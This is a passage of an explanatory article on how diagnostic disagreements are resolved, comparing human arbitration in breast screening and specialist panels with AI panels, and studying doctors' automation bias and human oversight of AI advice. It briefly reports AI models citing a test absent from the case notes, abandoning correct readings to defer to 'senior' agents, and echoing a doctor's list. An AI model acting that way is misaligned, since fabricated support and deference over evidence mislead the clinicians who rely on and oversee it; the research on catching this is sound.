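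For a diagnosis, the missing information may be the result of a test or scan that nobody has ordered yet, such as the scan of the aorta for the man with chest pain. An arbitrator could have the option to name the test that would settle the question, as well as to accept or reject the diagnosis.

The instructions for Yuan and colleagues' supervisor model prohibited it from proposing tests. In the case of the rib gaps, one doctor agent pointed out that an X-ray of the spine would distinguish between the two leading diagnoses. The supervisor noted that the imaging was pending but ruled without it.

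Microsoft's panel can order tests and did well on difficult published cases, but its researchers didn't compare ordering another test with further argument on the same disagreements. Such a comparison would also have to account for the harms of testing, since a scan can delay treatment, expose the patient to radiation or turn up a harmless abnormality that leads to more tests. When the patient is too unstable to wait for a test, the arbitrator has to decide from the notes it already has.

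## What happens when human specialists disagree and a senior doctor decides?

Breast screening has some of the best records of what happens after doctors disagree. In many European programs, two readers examine each mammogram (a breast X-ray) and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, the decision goes to a third reader or a consensus meeting. Women return for screening every two or three years, so when one reader's recommendation to recall is overruled, researchers can later find out whether it may have been right.

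When two readers disagree, neither opinion has a majority. The figures below therefore show how well arbitration preserves a correct opinion when one reader opposes it, which is easier than preserving it when two do.

### Cancers that only one reader suspected

*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) followed 487,118 women in Norway's screening program for two years. Two radiologists independently scored each breast from 1 for normal to 5 for high suspicion of cancer. If either gave a score of 2 or more, they discussed the case, and they consulted a third radiologist if they could not agree.

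The readers disagreed about 35,818 women. The consensus meetings recalled 8,810 of them, and 697 of those had cancer. They accounted for 23 percent of the cancers found at that screening, and a program that recalled women only when both readers were suspicious would have missed them.

The meetings dismissed the other 27,008 women. Of these, 97 were diagnosed with cancer before their next screening was due (an "interval cancer"), and the next screening found cancer in another 243.

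Not all of those 340 cancers could have been caught at the first screening, because some will have developed afterwards. Interval cancers appeared in 3.6 of every 1,000 women dismissed after the two readers disagreed, compared with 1.7 per 1,000 women whom both readers had cleared. At the lower rate, the dismissed group would have had about 45 interval cancers instead of 97. The analysis also compared women rather than individual spots on the X-ray, so a later cancer may not have been in the place that one reader had found suspicious.

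Cancers found after a dismissal could be serious. Interval cancers in dismissed women had a median size of 20 millimeters, and 42 percent had reached the lymph nodes, compared with 11 millimeters and 16 percent for cancers that the meetings caught after the readers disagreed. Delay may explain only part of this difference, since interval cancers in women whom both readers had cleared were about as advanced as those in dismissed women.

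Recalling every woman with a split reading would have avoided these dismissals, but it would have raised the number of recalls from 19,780 to 46,788. Arbitration exists largely to prevent such an increase. Diagnostic Imaging describes a British analysis of 805,206 women in which at least one reader wanted to recall 6.19 percent. Arbitration cut the recall rate to 4.08 percent, which was lower than the first reader's rate of 4.76 percent.

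### How much depends on the arbitrator

Smaller audits found similar results. Garnett (2011), in *Arbitration cancers*, reports that third readers at a screening service in the English Midlands settled 5,635 disagreements and sent 1,519 women for assessment, which found 128 cancers. Williams, Deane and colleagues (2021), in *Does arbitration work?*, checked 829 cases that arbitrators at another English hospital trust had returned to routine screening. Of these, 11 had a cancer in the same breast at the next round.

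Neither audit can show how many cancers a different arbitrator would have caught. A Dutch program came closer because it recalled every woman whose radiologists disagreed, and so learned which radiologist was right. In *Incorporation of the technologist's opinion for arbitration of discrepant assessments among radiologists*, Coolen, Lameijer and colleagues (2018) examined what would have happened if the technologist who took the X-rays had cast the deciding vote. Across 998 disagreements, the technologist's vote would have caught 40 cancers and missed 60.

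Arbitration can also do almost no harm. In *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues limited arbitration to disagreements over low-suspicion findings. The third reader reduced recalls without reducing the number of cancers found. The third reader had fewer cancers to miss in these cases, so the result is weak evidence about disagreements in which one reader strongly suspects cancer.

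Recalling a patient doesn't guarantee that doctors will find the cancer either. In a Swiss program, radiologists had discussed 26.1 percent of later interval cancers at a consensus meeting during the previous screening, although such meetings usually considered about 10 percent of all cases. They had investigated 13.5 percent further without finding cancer, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*.

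Some programs let the second reader see the first reader's decision, which might make the two opinions less independent. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* reports that second readers recalled 5.18 percent of women when they could see that decision and 4.73 percent when they could not. But first readers, who had no earlier decision to see, also recalled 0.26 percentage points fewer women in the second group. More than half of the apparent effect of seeing the decision may therefore come from differences between the groups.

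### Correct AI alarms that human arbitrators dismissed

Screening programs have begun to use AI as one of the readers. These systems are trained to read mammograms and are not language models, but they create a new kind of disagreement, in which human arbitrators judge a case that only the AI flagged.

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this on past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centers. They replaced the second human reader with Google's AI system, and pairs of experienced readers then arbitrated as they would in a clinic. The researchers already knew which women had developed cancer over the following three years.

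Arbitration removed most of the AI system's potential for earlier detection. Before arbitration, the human and AI readers together had flagged about a third of the cancers that were found only later, more than twice the share that two human readers had flagged. After arbitration, the share flagged by the human and AI readers fell to between 8 and 9 percent, compared with just under 6 percent for the two human readers.

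The arbitrators overruled 93 correct AI recalls. Of the 93 women affected, 13 had cancers that the original screening had found, 28 had interval cancers, and 52 had cancers found at the next round. The arbitrators also overruled 2,307 of the AI system's 3,124 false recalls, or about 25 for every correct recall they overruled.

Some of those 93 alarms were correct only by luck. The AI system draws a box around each area it finds suspicious, and experts had marked where the cancer was for 84 of the women. For 36 of them, the system had boxed the wrong place, so an arbitrator could correctly judge the boxed tissue to be healthy and still send home a woman with cancer. For 44 others, a box marked the cancer, but 20 of these women also had boxes elsewhere that may have distracted the arbitrators.

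Older mammograms also influenced the decisions. They were available for 75 percent of the wrongly dismissed women but only about half of all cases arbitrated with AI. The AI system did not use older mammograms, and 12 of 21 arbitrators surveyed called it unreliable when they were available. A spot that has not changed in three years is usually harmless, but a slow-growing cancer may also look much the same over that time.

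De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, used AI during real screening in Aberdeen. Human readers looked again at 1,345 women whom the normal process had cleared but the AI had flagged. They recalled 55 and found 11 cancers. Arbitrators had already cleared four of the 11, and the AI's flags led their colleagues to reverse those decisions.

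For the other seven cancers, the AI system had disagreed with both human readers, much like a correct minority on a panel of three. The review also recalled 44 women who did not have cancer, so it made more errors than it corrected. It still helped on balance if missing a cancer is more than four times as bad as an unnecessary recall.

Two German studies tracked the same kind of alarm. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added the AI system's alarms to one screening unit's consensus meeting. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a "safety net" that warns radiologists who are about to clear a suspicious image. The table counts only the alarms that the AI system added.

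| Program | Women with an AI alarm that humans reviewed | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aberdeen | 1,345 (12.4% of women) | 55 | 11 |
| One German unit | 861 (5.6%) | 149 | 10 |
| Germany, many units | 2,233 (0.9%) | 541 | 204 |

Human readers recalled 4 percent of the flagged women in Aberdeen, 17 percent in the single German unit and 24 percent in the larger German study. The programs used different AI systems and procedures, but this order is plausible because a system that flags fewer women can limit its flags to the most suspicious cases. The AI systems also missed cancers. In the single German unit, human readers found 13 that the system had not flagged, including four triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type.

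Human arbitrators seem to trust a colleague's warning more than a machine's. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) compared how they responded to each in a Swedish trial of 54,991 women. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the consensus meeting recalled 14.2 percent of the women flagged by only one radiologist and 4.6 percent of those flagged by only the AI system. Yet 22 percent of the recalled women whom only the AI had flagged had cancer, compared with 3.4 percent of those whom only one radiologist had flagged.

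Those last two percentages exaggerate the difference, because a stricter meeting will always find cancer in a larger share of the women it recalls. A fairer measure is the number of cancers found per 1,000 women flagged, which was about ten for AI and five for a single radiologist, even though the meeting recalled only a third as many women in the AI group. The meeting probably also dismissed some correct AI alarms, but only follow-up can show how many.

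*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) studied the same suspicion in an experiment with 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists reviewed marks made by either an AI system or another radiologist. After an equally wrong first reading, their odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high when the reading came from AI. But they also dismissed 13 correct AI findings. The paper's total for dismissed correct findings from any source is also 13, so the radiologists apparently never dismissed one from a human colleague.

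### Facts that only one person knows

Both readers of a mammogram see the same image, but on a hospital ward, one team member may be the only person who has heard the decisive fact. The psychologists James Larson and Caryn Christensen and their colleagues recreated this situation in experiments in the 1990s. Each team had a resident (a doctor in specialist training), a more junior doctor and a medical student. The three watched different versions of a recorded patient interview, so they all heard some of the same findings, but each also heard some that the others did not.

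When the teams met to make a diagnosis, they were more likely to discuss the findings that everyone already knew, and they brought them up earlier. They also made more wrong diagnoses when the facts pointing to the right one were scattered among the members. The most senior member, who led the team, helped keep facts that only one person had known in front of the group by repeating them more as the discussion went on.

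Raising a fact is harder when it contradicts someone senior. In an experiment published in 1966 by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues, a stranger claiming to be a doctor telephoned 22 nurses and ordered twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one were ready to give it before an observer stopped them. When Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 with a familiar drug and let the nurses talk to colleagues, only two of 18 were ready to comply. Neither experiment involved a diagnosis, but they suggest that people challenge authority more readily when they know the subject and can check with someone else.

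Deferring to a senior doctor does more harm when seniority doesn't bring better judgment, and a 2005 review by Niteesh Choudhry and colleagues gives reason to doubt that it reliably does. In about half of the 62 evaluations they collected, doctors with more years in practice did worse on every measure. Most of the measures concerned knowledge and adherence to current guidelines, and a doctor can fall behind on both but still be very good at recognizing a disease. Still, a record of how often a doctor's diagnoses have been right is a better guide to their judgment than years in practice.

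### A team checked against autopsy

Few studies of medical teams have an independent way to tell who was right. *The Diagnostic Yield of the Multidisciplinary Discussion in Patients With COVID-19 Pneumonia* (Calabrese, Pezzuto and colleagues, 2021) used autopsies of 27 patients who died at the University Hospital of Padua in the spring of 2020. Doctors who were not lung specialists had given all 27 a main diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia.

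Pairs of lung physicians, radiologists and pathologists reviewed the records. They classed COVID-19 pneumonia as definite, probable, possible or absent, depending on how much another disease contributed. The lung physicians and radiologists first judged the cases separately and then discussed them. The pathologists joined at the end, after examining a small piece of lung. One patient had no X-rays, so some comparisons include only 26 patients.

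| Who made the diagnosis | Matched the full autopsy |
|---|---|
| Original doctors | 11 of 27 |
| Lung physicians | 20 of 27 |
| Radiologists | 20 of 26 |
| Pathologists | 25 of 27 |
| All three specialties together | 25 of 26 |

The published case table shows that when the pathologists joined, two specialties disagreed with the third in eight of the 26 cases. The pair was right in three of these cases and the lone specialty in five. The team reached the right answer in seven, including four where it sided with the pathologists and they alone were right. In the eighth, it rejected the radiologists' correct view of a man with both COVID-19 and bacterial pneumonia. A majority vote among the three specialties would have been right in 21 of the 26 cases, compared with 25 for the team.

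There were four recoveries and no wrong overturns, but the pathologists had a large advantage. They had seen lung tissue, and the final diagnosis came from a fuller examination of the same lungs. Following them every time would have been right in 24 of the 26 cases. The study therefore shows that a team can recognize when one member has better evidence, but it is much weaker evidence that a team can find the best argument when everyone has the same evidence.

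The earlier discussion between lung physicians and radiologists was less successful. It changed six opinions: three from wrong to right, two from right to wrong, and one from one wrong category to another. In both harmful changes, one specialty gave up a correct "definite" for the other's "probable", and the pathologists later restored the "definite". A vote on the opinions that the three specialties had formed separately would have been right in 23 cases, so half of the team's four-case advantage over the later vote came from correcting errors that discussion had introduced.

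### When the panel's verdict becomes the right answer

Without an autopsy or long follow-up, there is usually no evidence that an outvoted minority was right. If doctors dismiss a warning at a meeting, the patient gets no further test that could confirm it. Lehnen and colleagues counted a woman as free of cancer if the doctors at the meeting recommended no further tests, so their combination of two readers and AI detected 100 percent of cancers by definition. Any cancer the doctors wrongly dismissed at the meeting would have counted as a correct dismissal.

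The problem is worse when a panel supplies the reference diagnosis. For *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) asked eight expert pathologists to classify 792 skin samples taken because doctors suspected melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. All eight agreed on 53.5 percent of the samples, and between five and seven agreed on another 37.4 percent. In that second group, the study used the majority's answer as the official diagnosis, so it counted all 531 dissenting votes as wrong.

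On the remaining 9.1 percent, no diagnosis had more than four supporters, and the most experienced pathologist decided. This pathologist diagnosed invasive melanoma, which has grown into the deeper skin, more often than any of the other seven. These deciding opinions accounted for 37 of the panel's 199 invasive melanoma diagnoses, including a third of those for the thinnest melanomas. The most experienced pathologist may have recognized early cancers that the others missed, or may have called harmless growths cancer. The panel's labels can't show which, because in these cases the label is that pathologist's opinion. The researchers released the samples for developing diagnostic AI, and a system trained on them would learn this pathologist's threshold for diagnosing invasive melanoma, whether or not it is correct.

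A study of childhood pneumonia went further and made dissenters change their answers. Robinson, Kellner and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of the diagnosis of pneumonia in Canadian pediatric emergency departments*, had seven specialists choose among no pneumonia, viral pneumonia and two kinds of bacterial pneumonia for 247 children. If at least four chose the same answer, it became the diagnosis. If not, the panel worked as follows:

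1. If most members had chosen some kind of pneumonia, those who had chosen "no pneumonia" had to pick a kind.
2. If no kind then had four votes, the panel dropped the less popular options and voted again.
3. A member who strongly disagreed could send the others a written argument.
4. If the majority had not changed its mind after seven days, the dissenter had to adopt its diagnosis.

Arguing in writing gave a lone expert a chance to persuade the others, which a simple vote does not. But an expert who failed to persuade them could record the disagreement only by moving a slider to show low certainty, so a reader of the final data could not tell a specialist who was unsure from one who was convinced the panel was wrong.

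Robinson and colleagues then used the panel's diagnoses to judge those of the emergency doctors. The emergency doctors had diagnosed typical bacterial pneumonia in 126 children, and the panel diagnosed it in 44. The panel had follow-up information that the emergency doctors lacked, so it was probably right more often. But if an outvoted specialist and the emergency doctor were both right about a child, the researchers counted both as wrong.

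### What carries over to AI panels

Any panel's dismissed diagnoses need follow-up. If an AI specialist proposed a disease that the treating doctors had missed, only records from after the patient's discharge could show that the diagnosis was right. The Norwegian study needed two years of follow-up to find its 340 cancers, and a test of an AI panel on slow-growing diseases would need at least as long.

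Discussing a case too early also seems to harm diagnosis by human specialists. The specialists in Padua sometimes gave up correct opinions after hearing a colleague's, as the AI agents tested by Nguyen and colleagues did.

These recovery rates do not apply to AI arbitrators. A screening arbitrator only decides whether a woman needs another test, which then gives a much firmer answer, while CAMP's arbitrator must accept or reject the diagnosis. Human arbitrators can also consult older images, and the pathologists in Padua had a tissue sample. An AI arbitrator that rereads the same notes as its panel has no such advantage.

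The experiments on unshared facts apply to only some AI panels. If every agent receives the full notes, no agent has a fact that the others lack. The problem arises when each agent handles a different kind of data, such as heart tracings or scans, or when a lead agent passes on a summary that leaves out the decisive finding.

The model that Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues tested abandoned correct readings when two "senior radiologists" disagreed with it. An AI agent has no career to protect, so fear of a superior can't explain this. Deference makes more sense among people, because a senior radiologist has at least read many more scans than a junior one.

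## Can a doctor recover a diagnosis that the AI panel rejected?

To recover a diagnosis that an AI panel rejected, a doctor needs a reason to look at the case again, access to the dissenting opinion, and the ability to judge which side is right. Suppose the emergency doctor treating the man with chest pain reads only that "the specialists favor a heart attack". That summary gives the doctor no reason to doubt the answer and leaves out the surgeon agent's argument for a torn aorta. The doctor may still think of a tear, but without the panel's help.

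No published trial appears to have measured how often doctors recover a correct diagnosis that an AI panel has outvoted. Better evidence exists on how doctors respond to a single AI's advice, and a little exists on what changes when they can see that several AIs disagree.

### When the advice is wrong

Doctors often follow wrong advice even when the notes contradict it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and the option of reading ChatGPT's recommendations. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Half received sound recommendations for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

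Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those given some flawed advice. This score also covers weighing the evidence and choosing sensible next steps. The leading diagnosis alone was correct 90.5 percent of the time with sound advice and 76.1 percent with some flawed advice.

Those averages understate the effect of flawed advice, because half of the advice the second group received was sound. If both groups did equally well on the cases where that advice was sound, the second group was right on only about 62 percent of the rest. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among doctors who read the flawed advice.

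*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened through the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that weakens the muscles. The AI recommended a diagnosis of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited a muscle test that did not appear in the case. A doctor with no special knowledge of either disease could have caught this by checking the recommendation against the notes.

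An earlier American experiment found a similar weakness with AI that reads X-rays. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge why patients had respiratory failure. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that rated pneumonia likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The clinicians were right about 73 percent of the time without AI, and the biased predictions lowered that by 11.3 percentage points, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

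Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the areas the model had relied on. For the biased models, it highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Physician's Weekly reported that accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the small improvement over seeing no heatmap could be due to chance. Clinicians still have to work out for themselves why the areas highlighted by a heatmap matter.

Experience gives doctors some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, so the radiologists had reason to trust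 the system before it began to fail. Doctors would come to trust a hospital panel that is usually right in the same way.

### When the advice is right

A doctor can also reject a correct diagnosis from the AI. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 42 orthopedic doctors diagnosed 40 written cases, each of a different rare disease. They then saw Claude Sonnet 4.5's main diagnosis and five alternatives for each case, and answered again. The model's main diagnosis was right in 36 of the 40 cases.

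The researchers counted a case as correct for the group of 15 senior doctors if a majority (at least eight) diagnosed it correctly. By that rule, the group solved 23 cases (57.5 percent) without the model's help and 33 (82.5 percent) with it. The doctors worked separately, so these figures don't show how they would perform as a team discussing the cases.

A majority threshold can exaggerate a small change, because going from seven correct doctors to eight switches a case from wrong to right. That exaggeration made little difference here, since the average senior doctor's own accuracy rose from 58.7 to 83.3 percent, and the average among the 27 less senior doctors rose from 42.2 to 68.8 percent.

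Even with the model's advice, both senior and less senior doctors did worse than the model alone. The 42 doctors gave 1,512 final answers on the 36 cases where the model's main diagnosis was right, and at least 269 of those answers were wrong. The published totals imply that the less senior doctors got at least 24 percent of these answers wrong and the seniors between 7 and 19 percent, so the seniors made better use of correct advice.

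No doctor in the study changed a correct answer to a wrong one, but they had few chances to do so, because most doctors in both groups had already missed the four cases that the model got wrong. The doctors also saw the same cases twice on one day, without access to textbooks, and the second look may account for some of the improvement.

One of those four cases resembles the recovery of a rejected diagnosis. The patient had asphyxiating thoracic dystrophy, a rare disorder that leaves the chest too narrow. The model chose a different main diagnosis but included the right one among its five alternatives. Most of the senior doctors missed the disease before they saw the model's list, and most diagnosed it correctly afterwards. Most of the less senior doctors still missed it. This is only one case, but it suggests that an experienced doctor can pick out a correct diagnosis that the AI ranked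 lower, if it appears on the screen.

Doctors with more expertise don't always make better use of AI advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors examined patients' Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. They disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16 percent of cases. A correct suggestion led them to change a wrong answer to a right one in only about 8 percent. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct answer even though the AI agreed with it.

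A doctor who reviews an AI panel can improve its results only by being right on split cases more often than the majority. The orthopedic doctors alone were far less accurate than the model, so overruling it whenever they disagreed would have lowered accuracy on the cases they reviewed. But panels split on the cases that are hard for them. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the majority in a panel of Qwen3-32B agents was right on only about 60 percent of two-to-one splits. A good doctor might well do better, though researchers would have to give doctors those same cases to find out.

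### Showing that the AIs disagree

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 doctors, comes closest to testing the effect of telling doctors about a panel's doubts. As in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, the doctors could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light next to each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the other half (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9 points).

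According to the registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the program averages the three ratings. The light is green if the average is 100 percent, red if it is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, and orange in between.

Averaging the models' ratings can hide one model's objection. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80 percent, ratings of 95, 95 and 20 average 70 and turn the light red, but ratings of 95, 95 and 65 average 85 and leave it orange. Even a red light only gives the doctor a reason to look, without showing which model objected, what that model would diagnose instead, or why. The trial tested the light and the accuracy figure together, so either could have produced the gain.

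Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, did show people each AI's answer and reasons, but the participants were online workers in Japan and the tasks were not medical. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, would commit another crime, or would want a second date. They answered alone, read the AIs' advice, and answered again. Each AI was right 70 percent of the time. The table gives the results for participants whose first answer differed from the majority of a three-AI panel.

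| Task | Kept a correct answer, AIs unanimous | Kept a correct answer, AIs split | Accepted a correction, AIs unanimous | Accepted a correction, AIs split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

People were much more willing to keep a correct answer when one AI agreed with them, but they were also less willing to accept a correction. Overall, those who had disagreed with the majority ended up right 47 to 51 percent of the time when the AIs were split and 53 to 57 percent of the time when the AIs were unanimous. The language models that Hussain and Nielbo tested showed a similar tradeoff when instructions made them resist their peers.

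The researchers did not choose which questions would split the panel, so the split questions may have been harder. Each question also had only two possible answers, so a dissenting AI could not suggest a new one. A doctor who has not considered a torn aorta stands to gain more from the surgeon agent's opinion than someone guessing an income would gain from a dissenting AI.

Too much disagreement may also be unhelpful. Advice from five AIs improved accuracy when they split four to one but made no clear difference when they split three to two. Some participants wrote that conflicting advice confused them.

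Clinicians seem to appreciate seeing alternatives. *CHORAL* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that predicts how a patient's condition will develop and shows clinicians where its agents disagree. Clinicians' ratings of this system and another differed most on how well each helped them recognize other interpretations. The researchers point out that these ratings don't show that the clinicians relied on the system at the right times. The two systems also differed in other ways, including how they retrieved and presented information.

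A dissenting diagnosis probably needs to come with reasons. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports a study of 101 American radiologists that compared ways for a language model to explain its diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. A list helped the senior doctors with the chest disorder, but a list alone gives a doctor no way to choose among the possibilities it adds.

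Zhu and colleagues recommend that a panel leave conflicting claims visible for a clinician to settle, and that clinicians give an agent's agreement little weight unless that agent has gone back to the original material. For the man with chest pain, the panel could usefully display: "Two agents favor a heart attack. One favors aortic dissection because blood pressure is much lower in the left arm." The doctor could then measure the pressure again in both arms, which takes a few minutes and adds evidence that no agent had.

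### Should the doctor answer first?

A doctor who records a diagnosis before seeing the panel's answer has an independent opinion to compare with it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis first, and others gave their own answers first. In both groups, the system then produced a table showing where the doctor and the AI agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis.

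Doctors scored 75 percent with ordinary reference materials, 82 percent when they answered before seeing the AI's answer, and 85 percent when they saw the AI's answer first. The gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored about nine points higher than those who answered before seeing it.

Among doctors who answered before seeing the AI's answer, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. This doesn't show that the table helped doctors tell good advice from bad, because the AI alone averaged 87 percent and a doctor who simply moved toward its answer would usually have gained. If a panel had rejected the right diagnosis, seeing its answer first could have lowered doctors' scores.

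The AI's analysis also changed when it was given the doctor's list. In a sample of 58 cases, its output contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time if the doctor had gone first, and 3 percent if the AI had. Much of that agreement therefore probably came from the AI repeating the doctor's list. A hospital that wants two independent opinions has to record both before it shows the doctor's to the AI or the AI's to the doctor.

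Making a judgment before seeing an AI's advice may not be enough to protect a doctor from bad advice. Bihorac describes an experiment in which 48 doctors listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI's advice became less and less reliable. Recording their own judgment first did not improve their overall accuracy.

Another approach is to have a doctor approve every case. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) adapts AMIE, a system that interviews patients, so that it collects the history but gives no individual medical advice. A primary care doctor later reviews its output in a "clinician cockpit" and decides what to tell the patient. This is modeled on how senior doctors supervise nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Routine approval gives the doctor a reason to look at each case, but whether the doctor notices a diagnosis that the AI dismissed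 still depends on how the cockpit presents it and how closely the doctor reads after approving many sound cases in a row.

### What the rules ask of human review

American law gives developers an incentive to show their system's reasoning. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that advises clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device. To be excluded, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. Software that analyzes medical images isn't eligible for this exclusion.

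The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, override it and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. This requirement did not yet apply to medical devices in late 2026.

Neither law specifically requires a panel to show its votes or a dissenting opinion. A developer could explain well why the majority diagnosed a heart attack and leave out the surgeon agent's objection. Jabbour and colleagues' results cast doubt on the assumption behind both laws that clinicians who can inspect an AI's reasoning will notice when it is wrong.

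### What it would cost to review every split

A hospital could send every case that splits the panel to a doctor, as breast screening programs do when two readers disagree. The doctors' workload would depend mostly on how often the panel splits. Judging from the number of model calls that Nguyen and colleagues recorded for their shortcut, the agents' first answers differed on roughly 10 to 60 percent of questions, depending on the model and the question set.

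The doctors who answered first in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent an average of 688 seconds on each case, or about eleven and a half minutes. If each review took that long, a hospital that ran its panel on 100 patients a day would need this much of a doctor's time:

| Share of patients with a split | Reviews per day | Doctor's time per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1.9 hours |
| 17% | 17 | 3.2 hours |
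| 60% | 60 | 11.5 hours |

The middle row matches the results for Qwen3-32B agents on licensing-exam questions, where the dissenting agent was right in 27.7 percent of two-to-one splits. At that rate, the hospital would need about 41 minutes of a doctor's time for each correct minority diagnosis that reached the doctor. Each recovered diagnosis would take more time, because the doctor would not accept every correct one.

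These times come from short written cases. A real patient's records take longer to read, though a doctor who already knows the patient could be much quicker. A panel that judges a list of diagnoses would also produce more reviews. If each of eight diagnoses independently had a 5 percent chance of splitting the panel, about a third of patients would have at least one split.

The hospital could save time by reviewing only the splits in which the outvoted diagnosis is dangerous and treatable, such as aortic dissection or sepsis. If those made up a fifth of the splits in the middle row, the reviews would take about 39 minutes a day.
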